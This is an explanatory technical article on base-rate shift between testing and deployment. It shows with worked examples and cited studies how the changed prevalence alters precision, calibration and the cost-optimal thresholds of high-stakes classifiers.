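# Base-rate shift between testing and deployment, and how it breaks the thresholds of high-stakes classifiers

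## Scores, thresholds and base rates

Base-rate shift is a difference in how common positive cases are between the population a classifier was tested on and the population it is used on. A classifier here means any rule that sorts cases into two groups, such as chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, or text messages that are and are not spam. Most classifiers now do this in two steps. First, a statistical model gives each case a score, which is higher the more the case looks like a positive one. The system then flags every case that scores at or above a threshold and lets the rest pass. A flag may set off an alarm, send a patient to a specialist, take down a post or add a name to a list of targets.

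Someone has to choose that threshold, usually using a test population, which is a set of cases whose true status the developers already know. The share of positives, called the base rate (or prevalence in medicine and the prior in statistics), may be very different in the deployment population. When the base rate changes, a threshold that was right in testing can produce mostly false alarms, or miss cases that now matter more, even though the model still separates positives from negatives just as well.

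### Error rates within each class

A flagged case is a true positive if it is positive and a false positive if it is negative. An unflagged case is a true negative if it is negative and a false negative, or miss, if it is positive. Two rates summarise how a threshold treats each class. Sensitivity, called recall in machine learning, is the share of positive cases that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of negative cases that it flags. Medical papers usually report specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate.

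Suppose a classifier's scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 for negatives and mean 2 for positives, both with a standard deviation of 1. The distributions overlap, so no threshold separates the classes perfectly. A threshold of 1, halfway between the means, flags 84.1% of positives and 15.9% of negatives. Raising the threshold to 2 cuts the false-positive rate to 2.3% but also cuts sensitivity to 50%. Lowering it to 0 raises sensitivity to 97.7% but also raises the false-positive rate to 50%.

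The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. For the two bell curves this area is 0.92, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Each axis is a rate within a single class, so the curve looks the same whether positives make up half the population or one case in a million. This makes it convenient for comparing models, but it doesn't show how likely a flagged case is to be positive.

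### What a flag is worth

A flag's value is measured by precision, which doctors call positive predictive value. This is the share of flagged cases that are actually positive. The flag rate, the share of all cases that the system flags, is easier to measure because it doesn't require the true labels. Here are the results of applying the bell-curve classifier, with its threshold still at 1, to 10,000 people at three base rates.

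| Base rate | Positives flagged | Negatives flagged | Flag rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,207 of 5,000 | 793 of 5,000 | 50.0% | 84% |
| 1% | 84 of 100 | 1,571 of 9,900 | 16.5% | 5.1% |
| 0.1% | about 8 of 10 | 1,585 of 9,990 | 15.9% | 0.5% |

Every row has the same model, threshold and error rates. Only the proportion of negatives changes. When positives are very rare, the 15.9% of negatives that the system flags far outnumber the 84.1% of positives that it flags. Positives become ten times rarer between the last two rows, but the flag rate hardly changes because almost everything the system flags at these base rates is a false alarm.

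Bayes' rule gives the same results directly. Writing b for the base rate:

precision = (b × sensitivity) / (b × sensitivity + (1 − b) × false-positive rate)

The rule is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds that a flagged case is positive equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. For the bell-curve classifier, this ratio is 84.1/15.9, or about 5.3. Odds of 1 to 1 become 5.3 to 1, a probability of 84%. Odds of 1 to 99 become 5.3 to 99, about 5%, and odds of 1 to 999 become 5.3 to 999, about 0.5%. A flag is equally strong evidence in each case, but whether it is strong enough depends on the starting odds. With this classifier, false alarms outnumber correct flags at any base rate below about 16%.

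Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured how the base rate affects the precision of a detector that scans stock-index futures for the price jumps that follow official economic announcements. They ran the detector on three pools of dates and checked each detection against the official record. Every date in the first pool had a Federal Reserve announcement, and all 126 detections were correct. The second pool contained first Fridays of the month, 82% of which had a payroll release, and precision was 91%. The third contained business days 6 to 16 of each month, about one in ten of which had an inflation release. In that pool, 487 of 596 detections matched no event, so precision was 18%. Averaging the precision of the first two pools would have predicted 95.5% for the third, whereas Bayes' rule gave 17.7%. The detector's false-positive rate was about 36%, which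 could not be measured in the first pool because it contained no negatives. The comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of the base rate, because sensitivity also fell from 90% in the first pool to about two thirds in the others, and the Bayes' rule forecast used each pool's own sensitivity.

At low base rates, the false-positive rate can matter more than overall accuracy. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images at a base rate of 1%, a plausible figure for a general stream of content. A single detector reaches 57% precision and an ensemble only 13%, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times higher. On the benchmark, the ensemble ranks above the single detector. The spam filter in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) keeps much higher precision. Its false-positive rate is 0.82%, and its precision falls only from 99.18% on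 a balanced test set to 86.36% when 5% of messages are spam. But if one message in a thousand were spam, its precision would be about 11%.

People are bad at this calculation. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of judging a positive result by the quality of the test while ignoring how rare the condition is, and it often goes together with mistaking sensitivity for precision. Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists a breast-cancer problem of this kind, and 79% failed to solve it, according to *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*. A balanced test set doesn't expose the mistake. At a base rate of 50%, the bell-curve classifier's sensitivity and precision are both 84.1%, so someone who confuses them will still get the right number until the system is used at a different base rate.

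The standard remedy is to present whole-number counts, as in the table above, but this helps less than its reputation suggests. The three online studies in *The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* used counts throughout, and only 14% to 17% of answers were correct. Counts also become awkward when one test follows another. For that situation, Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) propose odds and likelihood ratios in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, and test them in a randomised trial with medical and psychology students. With this method, a second test adds one multiplication, provided that its errors are independent of the first test's.

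### Scores as probabilities

Many models output a number between 0 and 1 that looks like a probability. The score is calibrated if it can be read as one, so that one fifth of all cases scored 0.2 are positive. A model calibrated on one population may not be calibrated on another. In the bell-curve example, a positive is about 7.4 times as likely as a negative to get a raw score of 2. A case with that score has an 88% chance of being positive at a base rate of 50%, a 7% chance at 1%, and a 0.7% chance at 0.1%. If a developer used the balanced population to convert raw scores into probabilities, the reported probability would be 0.88 at all three base rates.

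A score of exactly 1 is equally likely under either curve, so it provides no evidence, and the case's probability of being positive is the base rate. Flagging the case might be reasonable at a base rate of 50%, but at 0.1% it would make sense only if a miss were vastly worse than a false alarm.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examines the effects of base-rate shift across 30 medical image classification tasks. The shift worsens calibration, makes the old decision rule suboptimal and makes the reported performance figures misleading, even though sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

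### The prior-shift assumption

So far, the two bell curves have stayed fixed and only the number of cases under each has changed. This is called prior shift, or label shift. If y is a case's true label and x is the features the model observes, prior shift means that P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. Positives become rarer or more common, but the distribution of features within each class stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, when a person with symptoms is more likely than before to have the disease, but the disease still produces the same symptoms.

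*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that, under this assumption, the distribution of a fixed classifier's outputs within each class stays the same. This is because the outputs depend on the true label only through the features, whose distribution within each class does not change. The classifier therefore flags the same share of positives and the same share of negatives as it did in testing, so sensitivity and the false-positive rate carry over to deployment, but precision, flag rate and calibration do not.

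Other kinds of shift break this. Under covariate shift, the mix of features changes while P(y|x), the chance that a case with given features is positive, stays fixed. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. The meaning of the label can also change, as it did when the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced Sepsis-2 and defined sepsis by signs of organ dysfunction instead of signs of inflammation.

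Which assumption is more natural depends largely on what causes what. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of handwritten digit recognition, where a person's intention to write a 7 causes the image. How often people write sevens doesn't affect how they write them, so P(y) can change without changing P(x|y). Diseases likewise cause symptoms, so prior shift is a sensible first guess for diagnosis.

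When the features cause the label, the assumption that sensitivity and the false-positive rate stay fixed as the base rate changes is much weaker. Suppose a disease strikes 10% of smokers and 1% of everyone else, and a classifier flags all smokers. If half the population smokes, the base rate is 5.5%, sensitivity is 91% and the false-positive rate is 48%. If only a tenth smokes, the base rate falls to 1.9%, sensitivity to 53% and the false-positive rate to 9%. All three fall because there are fewer smokers, even though the risk to each smoker and nonsmoker is unchanged.

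The two assumptions can hold together in special cases. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of features that determine the label with certainty. Real data more often satisfy neither assumption. Butler and colleagues think that several things usually change at once in healthcare, so prior shift is best treated as a hypothesis to check in each deployment.

### Why test sets hold too many positives

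Test sets tend to have a much higher proportion of positives than the populations on which classifiers are used, partly because of how studies are designed. In a case-control study, researchers recruit people with and without a disease in whatever proportion suits them, often half and half. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker use this as their standard example of a training set whose base rate is unrelated to the real-world rate in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*.

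Balancing a test set also makes its estimates more statistically accurate. For its reader study, *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used all 129 eligible malignant lesions from several years of examinations and 129 benign ones drawn at random. A random sample of 258 cases from a population with a base rate of 1% would be expected to contain two or three cancers, far too few to estimate sensitivity. The drawback is that precision measured on the balanced set does not transfer to populations with a different base rate, as the paper warns. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the US regulator's guidance on software that marks suspicious areas in medical images, acknowledges that a trial in real clinical conditions may need an excessive number of patients when a disease is very rare, and allows an enriched collection of past cases as a possible substitute.

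Rare cases also take a lot of labelling to find. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes a moderation system built at OpenAI, reports self-harm content in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and threatening hate speech in 0.017%. At the first rate, collecting a thousand examples of self-harm by random sampling would mean labelling about 2.5 million prompts, so test sets are rarely built that way. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026) describes a benchmark for inspecting power lines from drones in which 37.9% of items have defects. The paper calls this proportion a "construction artefact", and reported rates on real lines are ten to a hundred times lower.

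The RARE25 challenge shows how much a test set enriched with positives can overstate a good model's precision. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes the challenge, in which teams competed to detect early cancerous changes in images of Barrett's oesophagus. Such changes are rare in people with the condition, but about 12% of the 26,408 test images were positive. The winning system had an area under the ROC curve of 0.920, almost the same as the bell-curve classifier, and its precision was 32% at a threshold that caught 90% of positives. The organisers then resampled the images to the ratio they expected in routine surveillance, a hundred normal images for each positive one. Median precision fell to 3.5%, and no team reached 4%. Applying Bayes' rule to the winning system's 32% gives 3.3% at the new ratio.

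That prediction works because the resampling changed only the proportions of the two classes. Saerens and colleagues state that this requires selecting cases by their label alone, never by their features. Many enriched datasets violate this condition. Markov and colleagues gathered much of their training data by selecting prompts to which an earlier model had given high or uncertain scores. This method finds up to 22 times as many rare cases, but it favours those the earlier model could already partly detect. A test set built this way would distort sensitivity and the false-positive rate as well as the base rate. The FDA guidance also permits "stress tests" that over-represent difficult images, which has a similar effect.

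If a person makes the final call, the error rates measured on an enriched set may depend on the base rate. According to the same guidance, enrichment will probably change how clinicians read the images, and Jaspers and colleagues cite research on visual search in which people miss a disproportionate number of targets when targets are rare.

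## Setting the threshold from the costs of the two errors

To set a classifier's threshold, someone has to decide how much worse it is to miss a positive case than to raise a false alarm, because error rates alone don't determine the right threshold. C_FP is the cost of a false positive and C_FN is the cost of a false negative, both in the same unit. For now, we assume that correct decisions cost nothing.

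Take a case whose probability of being positive is p. A flag costs C_FP if the case turns out to be negative, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Letting the case pass costs C_FN if it turns out to be positive, an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap as passing when p × C_FN ≥ (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

flag if p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/20, or 0.05. Twenty cases at exactly that probability contain on average one positive and 19 negatives, so flagging them all prevents one miss and causes 19 false alarms, which do equal harm. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* considers cut-offs between 0.05 and 0.30 for sending a breast-cell sample to an expert, which treat a missed cancer as between about 19 and 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary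 referral.

The base rate does not appear in this rule, because p already reflects it. A 5% chance justifies a flag whether positives are common or rare, as long as 5% is the correct probability in the deployment population. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) states the rule as a theorem for calibrated models and explicitly assumes that the base rate stays the same between training and deployment.

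### From probabilities to raw scores

The cut-off on a raw score does depend on the base rate. The odds form of Bayes' rule works for a single score as well as for a flag, with the likelihood ratio now being how many times as likely a positive is to get that exact score as a negative. Substituting this into the rule above, with b for the base rate, gives:

flag if likelihood ratio ≥ (1 − b)/b × C_FP/C_FN

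*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) attributes this rule to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 as part of signal detection theory. The right-hand side is also the slope of the ROC curve at the best operating point. An appendix from the National Academies gives a screening example in which a false positive shortens life by 0.05 years and detection lengthens it by 0.5 years. At a base rate of 10%, the best slope is 9 × 0.1 = 0.9, near the middle of most ROC curves. At 1%, it would be 99 × 0.1 = 9.9, much closer to the strict end.

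*Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection* (2026) keeps the two factors separate, although they could be merged into one weight, so that the result is easier to interpret. Separating them is also practical here because the first factor describes the population and the second is a judgement about harm, and moving a classifier to a new population may change either one without changing the other.

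For the bell-curve classifier, the likelihood ratio of a raw score x is e^(2x − 2). With a cost ratio of 19 and a base rate of 50%, the required ratio is 1/19, which puts the threshold at −0.47. At a base rate of 1%, the required ratio is 99/19, or about 5.2, and the threshold rises to 1.83. A raw score of 1.83 corresponds to a probability of 0.84 on the scale learned from the balanced population. A case with a reported probability of 0.84 therefore has only a 5% chance of being positive at the new base rate. The operator can flag the same cases either by rescaling the probabilities to the new base rate and keeping the cut-off at 0.05, or by keeping the old probabilities and raising the cut-off to 0.84.

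### The price of leaving the threshold alone

The costs below are for 10,000 cases at a base rate of 1%, so 100 cases are positive. One unit is the cost of one false alarm.

| Decision rule | False alarms | Misses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold recomputed for 1% (1.83) | 336 | 43.1 | 1,155 |
| Threshold halfway between the means (1) | 1,571 | 15.9 | 1,872 |
| Flag nobody | 0 | 100 | 1,900 |
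| Threshold carried over from 50% (−0.47) | 6,748 | 0.7 | 6,761 |
| Flag everybody | 9,900 | 0 | 9,900 |

In deployment, the carried-over threshold costs nearly six times as much as the right one, and three and a half times as much as using no classifier and flagging nobody. In the balanced population it was the best available choice, costing about 4,050 units per 10,000 cases, compared with 5,000 for flagging everybody. It becomes worse than flagging nobody once the base rate falls below about 3.5%.

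Under the stated costs, the recomputed threshold is better than the old one, even though it misses 43% of positives. Going back to the old threshold would catch 42 more positives but raise some 6,400 more false alarms. That is about 150 false alarms for each extra catch, and the stated costs justify only 19.

Underestimating the base rate can be just as serious. If the classifier were tuned for a base rate of 1% and then used where half the cases are positive, its threshold of 1.83 would cost about 41,000 units, ten times the minimum.

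Swets and colleagues describe a real case. Manufacturers set the thresholds of early HIV blood tests for screening donated blood, and nobody changed them when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. Estimated infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. With constant costs, the best likelihood-ratio threshold would fall from over 3,000 to nearly 1 across that range. The costs had changed too, since throwing away a pint of clean blood does far less harm than wrongly telling someone they have HIV.

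### When correct decisions also have costs

Correct decisions are rarely free. A patient whose cancer is found still has to go through treatment, and some die anyway. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, therefore starts from a cost matrix with an entry for each of the four outcomes. Adding C_TP and C_TN for true positives and true negatives, the rule becomes:

flag if p ≥ (C_FP − C_TN) / [(C_FP − C_TN) + (C_FN − C_TP)]

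Elkan requires each error to cost more than the correct decision for the same kind of case. If a false positive cost less than a true negative, for example, the best policy would be to flag everyone. Multiplying all four costs by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the decisions unchanged. The costs affect the decisions only through the ratio of the extra cost of a false negative to the extra cost of a false positive.

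*Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) fills in the matrix for ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. It measures each outcome by the percentage of patients who die or suffer severe illness, which it puts at 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a detected cancer, 5 for unnecessary surgery and 0 for a correctly reassured patient. The difference between a missed and a detected cancer is 80, so the cut-off is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

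Such a matrix is easy to fill in inconsistently. Elkan's example is the published matrix for the German credit dataset, in which lending to someone who defaults costs the bank 5, refusing someone who would have repaid costs 1, and either correct decision costs nothing. But refusing a loan has the same effect on the bank's cash whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. Suppose the bank has four customers, one for each cell of the matrix. It gains 1 on the loan that is repaid, loses 5 on the default, and neither gains nor loses on the two refusals, so it loses 4 overall. If all four customers had instead borrowed and repaid, it would have gained 4. The two outcomes differ by 8, but the matrix gives them total costs of 6 and 0, a difference of only 6.

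This mistake doesn't change the threshold. In a consistent matrix, approving a good customer costs −1 and both refusals cost 0. The two differences in the formula are still 1 and 5, so the bank should still refuse anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of default. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) shows why by splitting total cost into a part due to errors and a baseline, b × C_TP + (1 − b) × C_TN, that would remain even if every decision were correct. In a single population the baseline is the same for every classifier, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. But it changes with the base rate, and Elkan's two groups of customers contain different shares of defaulters. A matrix like this can safely set a threshold, but the bank can't use it to calculate how much better or worse off it would be in a new market. The tutorial on tuning thresholds for the machine-learning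 library scikit-learn still uses the 5-to-1 costs.

Double counting moves the threshold. If the bank counted the profit on a good loan as a gain and also counted the lost profit as a cost when it refused one, the first difference would be 2 instead of 1, and the threshold would rise from 17% to 29%.

Costs can also vary from case to case, and the right cut-off on the probability can vary with them. Elkan imagines a card issuer that gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction, loses $20 in goodwill by refusing a legitimate one, earns 2% on each legitimate sale and loses the full amount of any fraud it approves. Under the rule above, it should refuse a $10 purchase when the chance of fraud exceeds about 40%, and a $1,000 purchase when it exceeds about 4%.

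### Whose costs count

The hardest part is usually getting reliable cost data, which Wynants and colleagues note are seldom available and may not carry over to another time or place. A hospital with a long waiting list for specialists should treat a false positive as more harmful than a hospital with spare appointments would, because each unnecessary referral delays someone who needs to be seen. Patients and doctors also value the same outcomes differently, and Wynants and colleagues think the patients' views ultimately matter more.

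Asking clinicians for a ratio between the two errors is easier than asking them to put a value on each. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) frames the choice as how many unnecessary operations a clinician would accept to treat one cancer. Discussions with clinicians from several countries about the ADNEX model produced cut-offs from 5% to 40%, or from 19 unnecessary operations per cancer to 1.5. Going from 19 to 1.5 multiplies the required likelihood ratio by nearly 13, so disagreement this wide can move the threshold as much as a large change in the base rate.

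The person choosing the threshold often bears the consequences of only one of the two errors. In aircraft inspection, a missed crack endangers passengers, while a false alarm costs the airline money by grounding a sound plane. Swets and colleagues found that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high sensitivity but no false-positive rate, leaving pilots and air traffic controllers to deal with the false alarms.

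### Other ways to choose a threshold

Most thresholds come from a statistical target instead of a stated cost. The table applies common targets to the bell-curve classifier, recomputing the threshold at each base rate. The last column shows how many false alarms would have to be as bad as one miss for that threshold to be the best choice at a 1% base rate.

| Rule | Threshold at 50% | Threshold at 1% | Positives caught at 1% | Cost at 1% | Implied cost of a miss |
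|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated costs, 19 to 1 | −0.47 | 1.83 | 57% | 1,155 | 19 |
| Review capacity of 200 per 10,000 | 3.75 | 2.15 | 44% | 1,220 | 9.9 |
| Precision of at least 28.5% | flag everyone | 2.36 | 36% | 1,308 | 6.5 |
| Best F1 | 0.84 | 2.47 | 32% | 1,361 | 5.2 |
| False-positive rate of 10% | 1.28 | 1.28 | 76% | 1,439 | 56 |
| Correct probability of 0.5 | 1.00 | 3.30 | 10% | 1,720 | 1 |
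| Youden's index | 1.00 | 1.00 | 84% | 1,872 | 99 |
| Sensitivity of 90% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 90% | 2,529 | 174 |

A cut-off of 0.5 maximises accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, and so treats the two errors as equally bad. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing this equates wrongful imprisonment with wrongful release. Accuracy is still the standard measure in much of machine learning. Their automated review of 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences found that more than half of the papers at two of them used it. For ADNEX, a threshold of 31% gives the fewest errors and catches 88% of cancers, while the cost-based threshold of 6% catches 98%. The effect of the 0.5 cut-off also depends on which probabilities it is applied to. It flags almost nobody when applied to correct deployment probabilities at a base rate of 1%, but stays at a raw score of 1, the same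 threshold that Youden's index gives, when applied to probabilities learned on the balanced population.

**Youden's index** is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It contains no base rate, so the threshold that maximises it does not move under prior shift. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that the threshold stays fixed only because the implied costs of the two errors change with the base rate. At a base rate of b, maximising the index treats a miss as (1 − b)/b times as costly as a false alarm, a ratio of 1 at a base rate of 50% and 99 at 1%. Smits doubts that an oncologist would value a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men. He accepts that the index can suit a health system that screens low-risk groups with a cheap first test, where a positive result only means a visit to the doctor, and reserves strict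 criteria for high-risk groups facing invasive procedures.

**F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that for calibrated probabilities the best cut-off is half the highest F1 the classifier can reach. As positives become rarer, the highest reachable F1 falls, and so does the cut-off. For the bell-curve classifier it drops from 0.42 to 0.16, even though nobody's view of the harms has changed. A classifier with no information gets its best F1 by flagging everyone. Van Calster and colleagues assess 32 performance measures, and F1 is the only one that neither rewards correct probabilities nor has a clear statistical or decision-related purpose.

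**Fixing the sensitivity or the false-positive rate** leaves the raw threshold unchanged under prior shift, because each rate is calculated within a single class. Van Calster and colleagues find no basis in decision theory for requiring a model to find at least 90% of cancers, since the probability cut-off needed to reach 90% depends on the base rate and the specificity. In the bell-curve example, this requirement makes the classifier worse than using no classifier when the base rate is 1%. A 10% cap on the false-positive rate does better in this example, mainly because 10% happens to be fairly strict.

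**Minimum precision** does depend on the base rate. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of critical-care physicians in South Korea, who typically wanted at least 28.5% of a warning system's alarms to be correct. Meeting that floor requires a sensitivity at least 0.4 times the false-positive rate at a base rate of 50%, which even random guessing achieves, but 39 times at a base rate of 1%. The cost rule sets a minimum probability for each flagged case, whereas a precision floor sets a minimum for the average over all flagged cases. At a 1% base rate, the threshold with the lowest expected cost has a precision of only 14%, about half the physicians' minimum. If staff start ignoring all alarms once too many are false, each false alarm does more harm than its assigned cost suggests, and it is sensible to add a precision floor to the cost calculation.

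**Fixed capacity** means ranking the cases and reviewing as many as staff have time for. When positives become more common, the cost rule lowers the threshold and flags more cases, but a team that can review only 200 has to raise the threshold to keep the queue the same length. At a base rate of 50%, the team would review only 200 of the 5,000 positives. Capacity is often a real limit, but if the cost rule would flag far more cases than staff can review, that is evidence for hiring more reviewers.

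The rule for setting the threshold can reverse the ranking of two models. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compares a model with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 to one with 0.67, averaging each model's loss over a range of cost ratios. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the second model has the lower average loss (0.375 against 0.510). When the threshold is instead set so that the share of cases flagged matches the cost ratio, the first model has the lower average loss (0.188 against 0.248).

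### Net benefit

Net benefit turns the cost rule into a way of scoring a classifier. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare it to a trader's profit, with true positives as income, false positives as spending and the cut-off as the exchange rate between them. For a probability cut-off t:

net benefit = sensitivity × b − false-positive rate × (1 − b) × t/(1 − t)

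A cut-off of 10% corresponds to odds of 1 to 9, so nine false positives cancel one true positive. In a hypothetical prostate-cancer study, 10% of the men have a high-grade tumour, and a test detects 40% of these while wrongly flagging 10% of the other men. At a 10% cut-off, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9 = 0.03, which is equivalent to finding three cancers per hundred men with no unnecessary biopsies. Biopsying every man has a net benefit of zero, as does biopsying none.

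A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of cut-offs, alongside the results of treating everyone and treating no one. Readers who weigh the harms differently can compare models at their own cut-offs without first agreeing on a single cost ratio.

The net benefit formula includes the base rate, so a decision curve drawn from an enriched test set describes the wrong population. At a cut-off of 0.05 and a base rate of 50%, the bell-curve classifier has a net benefit of 4,787 true positives per 10,000 cases, slightly more than the 4,737 from flagging everyone. At a base rate of 1%, the same raw threshold gives a net benefit of −256, and moving the threshold to 1.83 raises it to +39. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by reweighting the test cases to the deployment base rate and adjusting the scores before calculating net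 benefit.

### The objection to pricing harm

It seems wrong to put a number on some harms. Many people would refuse to say how many guilty defendants a court should release to avoid one wrongful conviction, or how many needless operations are acceptable to save one life. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, says in a report on aviation security that choosing an acceptable trade-off between the two errors is "an inherently subjective value judgment".

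Smits replies that no one can avoid choosing a cost ratio, because any threshold in use is the best one for some ratio. The last column of the table above applies this argument. Strictly, the argument holds only where the likelihood ratio rises steadily with the score, as it does for the two bell curves. Otherwise, some thresholds are worse than an available alternative at every cost ratio.

The reply is stronger when the base rate changes. In the running example, the threshold of −0.47 implies that a miss is as bad as 19 false alarms when half the cases are positive. If the base rate falls to 1% and the threshold stays the same, it implies that a miss is as bad as 1,881 false alarms. An organisation that leaves the threshold alone to avoid a moral argument has therefore increased the relative weight it implicitly gives to a miss about a hundredfold. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) reach a similar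 conclusion about scientific inference, where philosophers have long argued that social values should affect how much evidence is enough. They find that choosing such a threshold requires information about base rates.

Still, the reply shows only which cost ratio would justify a threshold. It doesn't show that anyone accepts that ratio, or that benefits to one group can fairly offset harms to another. Someone who believes that people have a right not to suffer a certain harm can, without contradiction, set a limit on that harm and accept whatever consequences follow.

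They can also choose not to base the action on the score. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a system that predicts death among neurological intensive-care patients. Nearly 70% of the patients it classified as high risk in an outside hospital population survived to discharge. The decision curve suggested a net benefit, but the paper warns that the calculation leaves out the harm of wrongly predicting a death, which could lead doctors to give up on a patient too early. It therefore advises against using the threshold to limit or withdraw treatment.

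## Turning test results into a forecast for deployment

A test report describes how a classifier did on the test population, but whoever decides to switch it on needs to know what it will do in deployment. If the shift is a pure prior shift, the conversion needs four numbers: sensitivity and the false-positive rate from the test, the base rate in deployment, and how many cases arrive each day. For N cases a day and a base rate of b:

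correct flags = N × b × sensitivity

false alarms = N × (1 − b) × false-positive rate

missed cases = N × b × (1 − sensitivity)

Adding correct flags and false alarms gives the number of alarms per day, and dividing correct flags by that total gives precision.

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives. It catches 900 of the positives and wrongly flags 20 of the negatives, so its sensitivity is 90%, its false-positive rate 2% and its precision in the test 97.8%. A buyer wants to run it on 50,000 cases a day and estimates from past records that about 0.2% will be positive. The table gives the daily forecast at that base rate and at three others. In weighing errors, it counts each miss as 19 false alarms, as in the earlier examples.

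| Base rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Alarms | Missed cases | Precision | Cost | Cost of flagging nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in the test | 22,500 | 500 | 23,000 | 2,500 | 97.8% | 48,000 | 475,000 |
| 0.4% | 180 | 996 | 1,176 | 20 | 15.3% | 1,376 | 3,800 |
| 0.2% | 90 | 998 | 1,088 | 10 | 8.3% | 1,188 | 1,900 |
| 0.1% | 45 | 999 | 1,044 | 5 | 4.3% | 1,094 | 950 |

At a base rate of 0.2%, reviewers would face 1,088 alarms a day, 90 of them real. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing them would take about 91 hours a day, which would require more than eleven people working eight-hour shifts.

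The buyer's estimate of the base rate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which affects some of these forecasts more than others. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that the flag rate changes linearly with the base rate, with a slope equal to sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Here the slope is 0.88, so replacing 100 negatives with 100 positives adds only 88 alarms. Between base rates of 0.1% and 0.4%, the number of alarms rises by 13%, while precision more than triples. A rough estimate of the base rate is therefore good enough for deciding how many reviewers to hire, but not for deciding whether to use the classifier at all, since the system costs 37% less than flagging nobody at a base rate of 0.2% and 15% more at 0.1%.

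Publishing a range of forecasts is safer than publishing a single one. *An open-source, configurable machine learning pipeline for predicting blood culture outcomes* describes software that recalculates its test results for base rates from 5% to 15%, holding sensitivity and specificity at their measured values. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, recommend plotting precision against the base rate on a logarithmic scale. Their hypothetical classifier catches 60% of positives and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its precision is 86% at a base rate of 1%, 38% at 0.1% and 6% at 0.01%.

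These forecasts depend on error rates staying the same between testing and deployment. For their stock-futures detector, Huang and colleagues used the sensitivity from deployment, which a real forecaster would not have had. With the 90% sensitivity from the pool of Federal Reserve announcements, they would have forecast about 23%, compared with a measured 18%.

### Metrics that move with the base rate

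*Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) sorts 22 common metrics into eleven that change when only the base rate changes and eleven that don't. The table shows some of these metrics for a classifier with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%.

| Metric | Base rate 50% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.889 | 0.008 |
| F1 | 0.842 | 0.016 |
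| Matthews correlation | 0.704 | 0.074 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.700 | 0.014 |
| Accuracy | 0.850 | 0.900 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Sensitivity | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| False-positive rate | 0.100 | 0.100 |

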